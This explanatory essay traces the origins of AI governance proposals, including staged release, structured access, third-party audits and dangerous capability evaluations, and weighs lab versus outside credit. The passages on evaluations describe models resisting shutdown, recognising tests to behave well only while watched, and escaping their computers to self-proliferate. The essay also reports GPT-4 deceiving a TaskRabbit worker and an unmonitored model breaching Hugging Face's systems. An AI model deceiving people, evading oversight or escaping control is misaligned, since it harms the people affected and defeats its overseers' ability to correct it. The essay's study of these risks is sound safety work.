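# AI governance proposals co-written by AI developers and think tanks, and who should get credit for them

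## Who writes AI governance proposals, and what "originated outside the labs" could mean

AI governance means deciding who may build powerful AI systems, what rules they must follow, and who checks that they follow them. It includes laws, regulators' guidance and the policies that AI companies write for themselves. Much of the thinking about how to govern the most capable systems comes from a fairly small set of papers, the earliest from around 2019. Employees of the companies that the rules would apply to wrote many of these papers with researchers at think tanks, universities and nonprofits.

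Two of the best-known papers written jointly by company staff and outsiders came out within a few months of each other. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argued that companies should test new models for abilities that could cause mass harm, such as helping to build weapons. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) popularised the term "frontier AI" for highly capable general models that could threaten public safety, and sketched how governments might regulate them.

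One common answer to who should get credit for ideas like these is that they originated outside the labs (the companies that train leading AI models) and that the labs adopted them later. For example, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, says that it prototyped a way for developers to scale up their safeguards as measured capabilities grow, and that many developers have since adopted policies built on the idea. That may well be right, but "originated outside the labs" can mean several things, and a proposal may fit the description in one sense but not in another.

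### Developers, think tanks and evaluation nonprofits

Developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have direct access to their models. Shevlane and colleagues hold that nothing can replace testing inside the company, because its own researchers know how a model works and can examine it more deeply than an outsider with ordinary access. Developers also have an audience. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for work on AI safety and reliability than any major American university in the comparison. Citations measure attention, but they don't show who had an idea first.

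Company staff often lack time and freedom to publish. Miles Brundage, who spent six years at OpenAI and ran its policy research, left in October 2024 for roughly these reasons. He had helped write OpenAI's rules on reviewing publications and thought some such rules reasonable, but he explained in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that the constraints had become too much for him. He also wanted to be less biased, and conceded that "people are right to question policy ideas coming from industry". Leaving meant losing some inside information about the state of the art.

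Think tanks and university centres have time to develop proposals. The standard example is the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, founded it at Oxford in 2018, and it became an independent nonprofit in 2021. Its staff write research and advise governments and companies, and it runs fellowships for people entering the field. In its 2023 annual report, GovAI said that institutions felt pressure to act on AI but did not know what to do, and that concrete policy proposals were "in short supply". GovAI has an interest in saying so because it supplies proposals, but the description fits the period. A year later it reported that its work had directly informed policymaking in Britain, Europe and the United States, though this is its own assessment. Philanthropies and individual donors fund GovAI, and under its published conflict policy it takes no donations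 from for-profit organisations. A think tank cannot examine the inside of an unreleased model without the developer's help.

Evaluation nonprofits try to stay independent of AI developers while relying on them. METR and Apollo Research build and run tests for AI models, which takes technical staff and access that only developers can grant. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free "tokens" from the companies (model usage that a customer would have to buy). METR is therefore independent of them for cash but only partly independent for access, which it cannot work without.

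### How a joint paper gets written

The author list of a large policy paper is a poor record of who had the ideas, though readers tend to treat it as one. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) explains in an appendix how the report came about, candidly enough that readers can check the account against the author list.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* began with a white paper on the different dimensions of trust in AI. The organisers used it to choose experts for a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019, which drew 35 people from universities, industry labs and civil society groups. Five corresponding authors then led the writing, joined by some of the participants. After the first round of drafting, the core group recruited new authors to fill gaps in expertise. Specialists drafted the subsections they knew about. Outside reviewers commented on particular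 portions, but nobody formally peer-reviewed the whole report. Partly because of those comments, the core group narrowed the subject from trust in general to claims that outsiders can verify. The report has 59 authors.

Only 14 of the 35 people at the workshop are among the 59 authors. The other 21 attended a discussion that the report, by its own account, builds on, but they are named in the appendix. Another 45 authors are not on the attendance list, including three of the five corresponding authors. So the author list leaves out people who may have supplied ideas and includes people who joined after the main ideas had been raised.

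Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that fewer than a third of the participants were women and that people of colour were under-represented. They also wanted more geographic, political and philosophical diversity. This matters for credit too, because people who ask whether an idea came from "outside" the labs usually have in mind a few dozen people who already knew one another's work.

According to a note on the first page of the 2020 report, contributing could mean writing, research or review of one or more sections, and some authors contributed through the workshop or continuing discussions. Only the corresponding authors endorse the whole report. Anderljung and colleagues include a similar note, in which contributions range from writing to "participation in a workshop on a draft of the paper", but they also use asterisks to credit three of the 24 authors with work that included writing,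 and three more with editing, convening and detailed input. The other 18 are listed alphabetically, and readers cannot tell which of them rewrote a section and which only commented on one.

There are decent reasons for such a disclaimer. It lets a specialist contribute to one part without having to defend the rest, and lets a company's employee sign without committing the company. But it also undercuts much of the authority that the long list of names on the front page gives a paper, though policymakers mostly see the names.

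People can also influence a paper without being listed as authors. Shevlane and colleagues thank the participants in two events held in February 2023, three months before their paper appeared: an online discussion of its topic and a one-day workshop on testing for dangerous capabilities. A company's internal review can also shape a text by limiting what can be published. The number of authors who worked for a developer is therefore at best a rough guide to how much that developer shaped the result.

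### Four dates in the life of an idea

It helps to stop asking when "the idea" appeared and to date four events separately:

- **First statement:** someone publishes the idea in a recognisable form.
- **Elaboration:** someone works out the definitions, thresholds and procedures that would let an organisation carry it out.
- **First adoption:** a developer or a government puts it into its own policy.
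- **Writing into law:** a legislature or regulator makes it binding.

Political scientists usually define adoption differently. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) defines it as the point when an idea beats its competitors and becomes formal public policy, so a company's voluntary pledge would not count. AI companies' pledges have often come years before any statute, so a pledge needs its own date. Between an idea's first proposal and its adoption, academics, think tanks and officials spend a long time criticising and reworking one another's proposals, a process the political scientist John Kingdon called "softening up". By the end, many people have altered the proposal, which makes it hard to tell who should get credit.

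The proposal for third-party auditing is hard to date because one paper stated it and two later papers elaborated on it. In April 2020, Brundage and colleagues recommended a task force to study how outsiders might audit AI systems and who would pay. In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues listed external audits among the sources of evidence for decisions about training and releasing a model, and noted that few auditors yet existed. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues defined four levels of assurance, from checks that rely heavily on what the company provides to audits that could rule out material deception by the company.

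METR, then a team called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release in early 2023, but it does not regard those tests as audits. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes them as informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies, nobody formally expected the results to affect the release, and it lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs. By METR's account, then, developers adopted outside audits after early 2023, and how long after depends on how strictly one defines "audit".

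Describing an idea more broadly also moves back the date it was first stated, and so points to an earlier originator. The idea that someone independent should check is very old, while the idea that an independent team with access to confidential information should check an AI developer's safety claims is recent. Accountants were auditing companies long before anyone trained a language model, and Brundage and colleagues say in their 2026 paper that they are importing practices from older industries.

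Publication dates only show when an idea became public. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) has staff sort non-public information into six levels of sensitivity, and its rules cover relationships with labs, policy work and funding as well as access to models. This is a sensible way to keep a company's unreleased products from leaking, but it also means that some of the conversations in which a developer and a nonprofit worked out an idea together may never become public.

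### Three readings of "outside"

On the *authorship reading*, saying that a proposal "originated outside the labs" means that none of its authors worked for a developer when they wrote it. The main attraction of this reading is that anyone can check the claim from the proposal's first page.

The stricter *ties reading* requires that no author had a significant connection to a developer, such as a recent job, a board seat, shares or a contract, and that the authors did not depend on funders who also backed a developer or its staff. Few proposals would pass in a field this small, but failing would not show that a company had steered the text. Helen Toner, for example, sat on OpenAI's board when she co-wrote a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. Fortune (2024) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had rebuked her for it.

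Under the *practice reading*, a proposal originated outside the labs only if no company was already doing what it proposes, regardless of who wrote it. If a company was, the outsiders described or improved a practice that had begun inside. This reading is the hardest to test because companies do not publish most of what they do.

The readings can give different answers about the same proposal. In an invented case, three university researchers propose that every developer should rehearse withdrawing a released model within an hour, in what they call a recall drill. None of the three works for a developer, so the proposal passes the authorship reading. It fails the ties reading because one of them left a developer's safety team the year before, and it fails the practice reading because engineers at another company have been quietly running such drills for months. If a developer's employee were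 instead one of the authors, and no company had ever tried a recall drill, the same proposal would fail the authorship reading and pass the practice reading.

*Frontier AI Auditing* is a similar, real case. It passes the authorship reading because none of its 48 authors lists a leading developer as an employer. It fails the ties reading because its lead author, Miles Brundage, had left OpenAI fifteen months earlier, and two of his co-authors, Cullen O'Keefe and Girish Sastry, had signed the 2020 report as OpenAI staff. It passes the practice reading only in part. The paper describes its lowest level of assurance as the peak of current practice, so companies and assessors had already reached it, but the two highest levels are not yet feasible, so nobody can have been practising them.

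People usually use the authorship reading, but it settles the least. Credit for an idea should depend on the practice reading and on when the idea was first stated. The ties reading is more useful for deciding whether to trust a proposal, though readers should tolerate some ties. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors be required to disclose financial relationships, and that people moving between companies and audit work, in either direction, go through cooling-off periods. They wrote those rules for auditors, but it seems fair to ask people who write policy papers for at least the disclosure.

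### What depends on the answer

Who wrote a proposal matters because most legislators cannot judge it on its merits and rely instead on who is speaking. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives an example from the other side of the debate, an article urging policymakers to gather more evidence before they pass far-reaching AI rules. Five of that article's 17 authors had affiliations with for-profit companies that it did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI businesses. Their argument may be sound, but a policymaker would have read it differently had the article disclosed those affiliations.

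Donors also have a stake in where proposals originate. A grant to a think tank pays for new policy if think tanks regularly produce ideas that companies would not have reached alone, but only for a write-up if the companies were already following the practice. A write-up can be worth having, because other companies can copy a practice once somebody has described it. Still, donors should know which of the two they paid for.

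The answer also affects how much trust voluntary rules deserve. A developer may promise to follow a safety standard and point out that independent researchers devised it. That outside origin is worth something, because the people who chose the test had less reason to choose an easy one. It is worth much less if the developer sets its own pass mark or decides whether to disclose the result. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out of a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR was an outside assessor by almost any definition, and the companies had no right to approve its public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing before approving the release of its information, and METR acknowledged that its need for good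 working relationships had affected which redactions it contested.

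## Staged release, API access and the 2020 report on verifiable claims

OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 in February 2019 and declined to publish the full version. This was unusual, because AI researchers generally shared their trained models for anyone to download. In OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company's staff wrote that they feared people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. They published a much smaller version and kept back the training data, the training code and the full model's weights. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model and can also alter it.)

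OpenAI acted first in this case and again a year later, when its staff led a large report on how developers could back up their safety claims. But outsiders had proposed some of the ideas before OpenAI acted on them.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019, OpenAI's staff called their decision to release only a small version of the model an experiment, and promised to discuss it again after six months. In May they introduced the term "staged release" for publishing larger and larger versions of a model over time, so that people can study each one before the next arrives. MIT Technology Review treated this as a change of position, and it does look like one, since in February OpenAI had not promised to release the full model at all. The four versions came out in February, May, August and November, and grew from 124 million weights to 1.5 billion.

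Academic language researchers mostly disliked the decision. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), published the day after the announcement, summarised their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to get media attention. The charge about publicity is hard to test. OpenAI then spent nine months studying the model's risks with outside partners, which a publicity stunt would not have required, but it could have wanted both safety and attention.

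The partners were four university teams. The Cornell team studied whether people believe disinformation written by a model, and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon team looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin team tested whether software could detect the model's text. Some of their findings appear in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), which has 15 authors, nine of them at OpenAI.

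OpenAI set the terms of these partnerships and published a summary of them. A partner had to report on its research every four weeks and give OpenAI any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. It could publish only with OpenAI's written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. OpenAI limited its own liability but not the partner's. Though one-sided, the terms left partners freer to publish than METR was when it tested GPT-4 under a non-disclosure agreement about four years later.

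In one of the Cornell team's experiments, 72% of a group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. The team also found that each increase in the model's size improved its ability to fool people by less, which made releasing the larger versions look less dangerous. Solaiman and colleagues found minimal evidence of misuse, and OpenAI released the full model in November.

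This doesn't show that staging prevented any harm. OpenAI's staff monitored public forums but acknowledged that they could not easily observe state-backed groups. Other people could also build the same thing, which limited how much time the delay gained. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that by August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could build one.

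According to OpenAI, two other groups explicitly adopted a similar approach within six months. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington withheld the larger versions of GROVER, their news-writing model, and Hugging Face, an AI company, withheld a large conversational model. Four years later, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) still described staged release as a recommended tactic. However, a model can leak before its planned release. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and meant to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

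Outsiders had discussed holding models back before OpenAI did it. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) weighed the effects of sharing code, data and capabilities, and judged the short-term effects of more openness mostly beneficial. The closer forerunner was *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in which Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) suggested that researchers in especially worrying areas should assess the risks of a result before publishing it. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge led the report, and only three of its 26 authors were at OpenAI.

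People who had made the suggestion brought it to OpenAI. Miles Brundage was at Oxford when the 2018 report came out. A year later he was at OpenAI and co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement with Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, two of the report's OpenAI authors. Allan Dafoe and Rebecca Crootof, who had co-written the report from outside OpenAI, commented on drafts of the announcement.

### GPT-3 and the principle of structured access

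From June 2020, customers could use OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, only through an API. This interface let a customer's software send text to the model on the company's servers and get text back. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. Selling access would pay for its research, and most people could not afford to run such a large model themselves. The company could respond to misuse by cutting off a customer, which it could not do once people had downloaded the model.

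OpenAI acted on misuse, though it came last on the list. Its staff reviewed every application before launch, asking how open-ended it was, how risky, and who would use it. They were much slower to admit academics, and tens of thousands applied for a research programme that began with very few places. The commercial side grew quickly, and in September OpenAI (2020) announced that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products.

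By 2018, companies were already selling the use of image recognition and similar models without releasing the models or revealing how they worked. Brundage and colleagues noted this that year and asked, as a question for further research, whether such "central access" could be a template for improving security, allowing wide use of a capability while reducing malicious use. This was most of the reasoning behind the GPT-3 API, which came two years later.

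Toby Shevlane, then at Oxford and later at Google DeepMind, turned the arrangement into a general principle in January 2022, nineteen months after the API opened. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) starts from the observation that a trained model is both information and a tool. It is a file that people can copy and inspect, and it does useful work when run. In earlier debates about publication, people had treated models as information and discussed how much of it to share.

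Shevlane argues that no amount of published information about a model is right, because people who know enough to use the model can use it for anything, and people who know less can't use it at all. For example, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users could get nothing out of the model unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it. Information also can't be taken back, and the people who receive it can pass it on.

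The alternative is to let people use the tool without handing over the information. The developer then needs two kinds of control. *Use controls* govern who may use the system and for what, through either the model's design or procedures such as vetting customers. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from retraining the model to remove its safeguards, or from building a copy without them. The two kinds depend on each other, since a safeguard does little good if a user can remove it. Shevlane prefers to keep the model on the developer's servers because both kinds are easier to enforce there. The developer can monitor how people use the model, change the rules, limit the number of queries and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful.

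Shevlane was generalising from OpenAI's 2020 API for GPT-3 and from commercial services such as Google's image-recognition interface. He treated the staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 as an example of the older approach, which he calls selective disclosure. The smaller versions of GPT-2 that OpenAI published were worse at everything, including harmless uses, and OpenAI had no control over what people did with them.

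One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the companies that own the models. Shevlane replies that publishing a model gives each user a freedom but gives nobody a say in how others use it, and that wide availability doesn't always help the weak. Handcuffs, for example, are easy to buy but mostly help the police. This is a good answer to people who equate open publication with democracy, but it doesn't show that a company will use its power well. On that point, Shevlane argues that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a summary for GovAI, he noted that OpenAI was making its own decisions about GPT-3 and suggested that a neutral third party could make them.

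Outsiders had already proposed giving independent bodies a role in deciding who gets access to models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing theirs after an unflattering report. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) still recommended an independently mediated access programme. Developers had adopted the part of structured access that gave them control over their models, but not the part that would have made them share that control.

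### Ten mechanisms for checking a developer's claims

By 2020 more than 80 organisations had published principles for developing AI responsibly, but outsiders had little way to tell whether they followed them. In April 2020, Brundage and colleagues addressed this problem in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They wanted developers to make "verifiable claims", statements specific enough that evidence could count for or against them, and proposed ten mechanisms for producing that evidence.

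The report lists authors from 30 institutions. Ten authors give OpenAI as an affiliation and five give Google. Five authors led the writing, and only they endorse the whole text. Two of them worked at OpenAI, one had done part of the work at OpenAI, and two were at Cambridge.

Four of the mechanisms concern institutions, and the most ambitious is third-party auditing. An outside auditor would see a developer's confidential material and report whether the developer's claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness were accurate. Nobody had yet established techniques for auditing AI systems. Brundage and colleagues did not settle whether government bodies or private firms should do the auditing, and they doubted that licensing auditors would be feasible in such a varied field. They suggested that a government might set the required outcomes and let private overseers compete to deliver them,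 but insisted that private auditing should complement government regulation, not replace it.

Red teaming means trying to make a system fail by acting as an attacker would. The practice comes from computer security, and the 2018 report had already suggested it for AI. By 2020, a growing number of AI companies had red teams. Brundage and colleagues asked developers to do more red teaming and share their methods. They also proposed a community of red-teamers from several organisations, who could spot attacks that worked against more than one company and spread the cost among developers, including smaller ones. The difficulty would be protecting each company's secrets from the others.

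Software companies had for years paid "bug bounties" to outsiders who found security flaws. Bias and safety bounties would extend these payments to people who show that an AI system treats some group unfairly or behaves dangerously. Without them, people who found such problems often had to go to the press or complain on social media. The report raised several questions to settle first, including how much to pay for flaws of different severity and when to make them public. Many flaws in AI systems have no ready fix, but the report suggested that a developer might still pay to learn about them so that it could warn users. Co-author JB Rubinovitz, of the company Remedy.AI, had already explored bias bounties.

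Incident sharing means publishing cases in which an AI system caused harm or could have. Companies mostly publicise their successes, because a company that reports an incident bears all the embarrassment while everyone else can learn from it. Brundage and colleagues wanted a trusted third party to collect reports confidentially and remove the names, and dedicated researchers to look for patterns. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society groups together, had already begun a database of incidents from public sources.

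The other six mechanisms are more technical:

- **Software:** audit trails that record how a safety-critical system was built and used; research on interpretability, which tries to explain what goes on inside a model; and tools for training models without exposing personal data.
- **Hardware:** security features in AI chips; a detailed measurement of the computing power that goes into a single project; and public money for academics' computing, so that they can check what companies report.

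Most of the ten recommendations are for developers to carry out, alone or with others. Only the last, to fund academic computing, is addressed to government, and none proposes a legal requirement. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that verifying claims would not be enough without governments and standards bodies to align developers' incentives with the public interest. But a company could accept every recommendation without agreeing to be regulated, and a group with fewer company employees might have written a different list.

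### The auditing recommendation, 2020 to 2026

Developers were slow to accept outside scrutiny, and the forms they accepted were weaker than an audit. In 2021 *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* recommended auditing models during a staged release, while problems could still be fixed. Shevlane reported a promising start at Twitter, a social media company rather than a leading AI developer, which had begun working with the nonprofit OpenMined so that outside groups could audit its models and data. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude nearly three years after the 2020 report, but it does not count those tests as audits. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) describes OpenAI's checks on GPT-4 as a prototype and an independent external audit as the ideal.

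Governments took up the idea in vague terms. Three leading labs pledged to give Britain "early access" to their models, but GovAI's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* pointed out that nobody had yet put the pledges into operation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) observes that the code doesn't specify what "appropriate" means, and that in practice evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time.

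In January 2026 Brundage, who had left OpenAI, and colleagues published *Frontier AI Auditing*, a detailed plan of the kind that the task force proposed in the 2020 report might have written. Under the plan, auditors would use secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims, and would also judge the company's practices against outside standards. They would examine the whole organisation, including models that only its own staff use. An audit's conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed, because a report on an AI system can be out of date within days.

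The paper recommends the lowest of its four levels of assurance as a baseline for all frontier AI, and the next one up as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At that second level the auditor sees more confidential information and depends less on what the company chooses to report. This seems close to the 2020 report's description of auditors with privileged access to private information. If so, after nearly six years the companies still had not met the first proposal's idea of an audit. In 2026 developers could still influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments, and usually arranged them through one-off contracts that the public rarely saw, whereas OpenAI had published its terms in 2019.

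The 2020 version of the proposal would have had auditors check claims about fairness and privacy. The 2026 definition mentions only safety and security, though theft of user data is among the risks it covers. The new version also gives government a larger role. It calls for an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the nonprofit that oversees the accountants of American listed companies, with standards that need government approval. It would also have governments include audits in their purchasing rules. Who should pay for audits remains unsettled. Brundage and colleagues worry about auditors who depend on the companies they audit, and urge people to explore other ways of paying auditors.

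### Inside or outside the labs?

By any interpretation, staged release originated inside a lab. OpenAI's staff wrote the announcement, named the practice and carried it out before anyone else had worked out the details. Outsiders can claim at most that they proposed the general idea earlier, in the 2018 report, which also had OpenAI authors.

Structured access passes the authorship reading, because Shevlane wrote the paper alone and gave Oxford as his only affiliation. It fails the practice reading because, by his own account, he was describing what OpenAI and Google already did. He deserves credit for explaining why the arrangement works and for proposing that someone other than the company should decide who gets access. That proposal passes the practice reading, because OpenAI was making those decisions itself. On the ties reading, his later job at DeepMind is weak evidence about a paper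 he wrote before he had it.

The 2020 report fails both the authorship reading and the ties reading, since OpenAI staff helped to lead it. On the practice reading, its ten mechanisms have to be judged separately. Companies were already doing their own red teaming. Bounties for security flaws were common, but bounties for bias were new, and the report attributes the idea to one of its outside authors. No developer was undergoing the kind of third-party audit the report described, so that proposal passes the practice reading.

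Assigning credit by where authors worked gives an odd result for auditing. Seven people signed both the 2020 report and the 2026 paper. Four of them, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, were outside the labs both times. The other three, including Brundage, left OpenAI in between. The audit proposal therefore counts as a lab proposal in 2020 and an outside proposal in 2026, largely because three people changed jobs.

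## Model evaluation for extreme risks, May 2023

Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to run two kinds of test before deciding whether to train or release a model. A *dangerous capability evaluation* shows whether the model could do something very harmful, and an *alignment evaluation* shows whether it would tend to do harm, for example by resisting shutdown or pursuing goals that nobody gave it. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues had asked how outsiders could check what a developer says about its AI systems.

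"Model evaluation for extreme risks" defines extreme risks as those involving tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in economic or environmental damage, or severe disruption of the social and political order, such as war between states or a significant decline in the quality of public debate. Developers already tested models for bias, toxicity and truthfulness, but very few tests targeted harm on this scale. The paper leaves out harm from models that are bad at important jobs, because ordinary accuracy tests can catch that. It also excludes harm that depends mostly on how AI interacts with the wider economy and politics, because testing a model reveals little about it.

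### The nine capabilities

Shevlane and colleagues listed nine capabilities to test for, and did not regard the list as complete:

- **Cyber-offence:** finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems while evading detection.
- **Deception:** telling believable lies, keeping track of what to withhold, and impersonating a human.
- **Persuasion and manipulation:** changing people's beliefs, and getting them to do things they otherwise wouldn't.
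- **Political strategy:** planning how to gain and use political influence when many actors are involved.
- **Weapons acquisition:** getting hold of existing weapons, or helping to build new ones.
- **Long-horizon planning:** making plans with many steps and adapting them when something goes wrong.
- **AI development:** building new AI systems, or greatly speeding up people who build dangerous ones.
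- **Situational awareness:** knowing that it is a model, and telling whether it is in training, under evaluation or in use.
- **Self-proliferation:** escaping from the computers it runs on, earning money, and paying for computing power to run many other AI systems.

Some of these capabilities are harmful in themselves, while others mainly help a model evade human control. The worst scenarios combine several of them. A user or a hired worker could supply any that the model lacks.

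"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed a rule of thumb that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, *assuming* it is misused or misaligned (has goals its developer did not intend). To release such a model, the developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that the model will behave as intended.

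The rule is rightly cautious, because alignment evaluations are much harder to do well than capability evaluations. A model might say in a test that it doesn't mind being shut down and still resist when it has a real chance to. It might also recognise the test and behave well only until it ends. Shevlane and colleagues admitted both problems, and recommended testing in a wide range of settings and studying the model's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

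### From test results to decisions

The evaluation results were meant to affect four kinds of decision, and the paper called training the first line of defence. Before a large training run, the developer would test earlier and smaller models and try to forecast what the new one could do. It would test again at regular intervals during the run. If the results were worrying enough, it should delay or pause the run, and could then look for the cause, change its methods or train a weaker model. The paper advised developers to make a pause easier by keeping other useful work ready for the idle computers and avoiding firm promises to customers and investors about release dates.

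The developer would first deploy the model on a small scale, then widen access as evidence of safety built up. It would keep testing after release, because users find new uses and the company continues to update the model. Models that only the company's own staff use might need testing too, since a coding assistant could insert subtle flaws into the code it writes.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* proposed that developers report worrying results to one another, to auditors or to regulators, and share their risk assessments before release. A drawback is that rivals who learn of a strong new model may rush their own. The paper suggested that developers might tell each other promptly about alignment problems but report dangerous capabilities only when a model passes some high threshold. It also advised developers to guard against security threats from insiders, outside attackers and the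 model itself.

The company's own staff would run some of the tests, possibly through a group that is independent of the teams building the models and reports directly to the company's leaders. Outside researchers would run others, probably through an API, and could explore whatever they thought important. Independent auditors would also test a model to judge whether it was safe to release, or to train at all.

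Testing has its own hazards. If a developer trains a model to pass a known test, the test stops measuring anything. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* compared this to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, and also warned that a badly run test of self-proliferation could cause actual proliferation. Something close to this happened in 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

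### Thirteen authors at developers, eight outside

The paper has 21 authors. Thirteen worked for developers: ten at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI (Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo) and one at Anthropic (Jack Clark). The first author, Toby Shevlane, and the last, Allan Dafoe, were at DeepMind. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last is usually the senior person, so DeepMind has the strongest claim to have led the paper.

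The other eight came from nine organisations. Ben Garfinkel and Markus Anderljung were at GovAI, and Jess Whittlestone was at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Noam Kolt was at the University of Toronto and Shahar Avin at Cambridge. Divya Siddarth listed both Oxford and the Collective Intelligence Project, and Yoshua Bengio listed the Université de Montréal and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. Paul Christiano was at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit he had founded.

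So the paper clearly fails the authorship reading, but the count of 13 to eight makes the two sides look more separate than they were. Dafoe had founded GovAI, and Shevlane had written *Structured Access* at Oxford the year before. Leung, of OpenAI, helped organise the workshop on dangerous capabilities that the paper draws on. Miles Brundage, then also at OpenAI, is among the 22 people thanked for comments. Seven of the 21 authors also signed *Frontier AI Regulation* two months later.

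### Testing before the paper

Shevlane and colleagues wrote that work on these tests was already under way, and gave examples from three organisations. They did not claim to have invented the tests.

ARC's evaluations team, later METR, had tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation. In one test, GPT-4 wrote deceptive messages for the testers to send to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. OpenAI and its outside red-teamers had tested GPT-4's skill at cyberattacks and its ability to buy certain chemicals. At DeepMind, Mary Phuong led a project that included the game Make-me-say, in which a model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

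ARC has a good claim to credit for self-proliferation testing. It is the only outside organisation among the three, and "Model evaluation for extreme risks" cites its work both as an existing effort to build such tests and as an example of an external audit, though METR now claims less for that work. But ARC depended on OpenAI and Anthropic for access. Public sources don't show which of the three organisations began first, because companies do not publish the dates of their internal experiments.

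"Model evaluation for extreme risks" also takes incident sharing from the 2020 report. It cites a 2021 paper by Whittlestone and Clark for the idea that governments should track dangerous capabilities. Both co-wrote the 2023 paper, Whittlestone from a think tank and Clark from Anthropic.

On the practice reading, the tests had already begun, both inside and outside the labs. Shevlane and colleagues added a common list of things to test for and an account of which decisions should depend on the results. In May 2023, neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had a published policy that tied those decisions to such tests.

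### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. OpenAI said the framework would rest on "science-based determinations of when and how it is safe to proceed". The first of its five elements was to track catastrophic risk levels through evaluations, and OpenAI would rate each model before and after adding safeguards. Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. By late 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers with such policies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

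The May 2023 paper called on developers to write internal policies for running dangerous capability tests and responding to the results. The two companies did so, and staff from both are named on the paper as co-authors, so it is reasonable to treat their frameworks as adoptions of the idea. It is less clear that the paper caused them. Anthropic had published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023, and the later frameworks resemble that too. A footnote in the current edition of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists the wider work that informed it, with links to the British government, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and an industry body. The footnote omits the May 2023 paper, although Google's own staff led it.

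Google's method is close to the one that Shevlane and colleagues described. For each danger, Google identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and defines a "critical capability level", the minimum capability a model would need to cause that harm. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, it runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close the model is to these levels. It also sets an alert threshold somewhat below each level, to flag that a model may reach it before the next full assessment. If a model reaches a critical level, Google must write a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable), and an internal governance body must accept it before release.

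Some of the levels are easier to check than others. On AI research, a model reaches the higher of two levels if it can fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost. That is demanding, but Google could test it. For cyberattacks, a model reaches the level if it can help enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", which leaves Google a lot of room for judgement.

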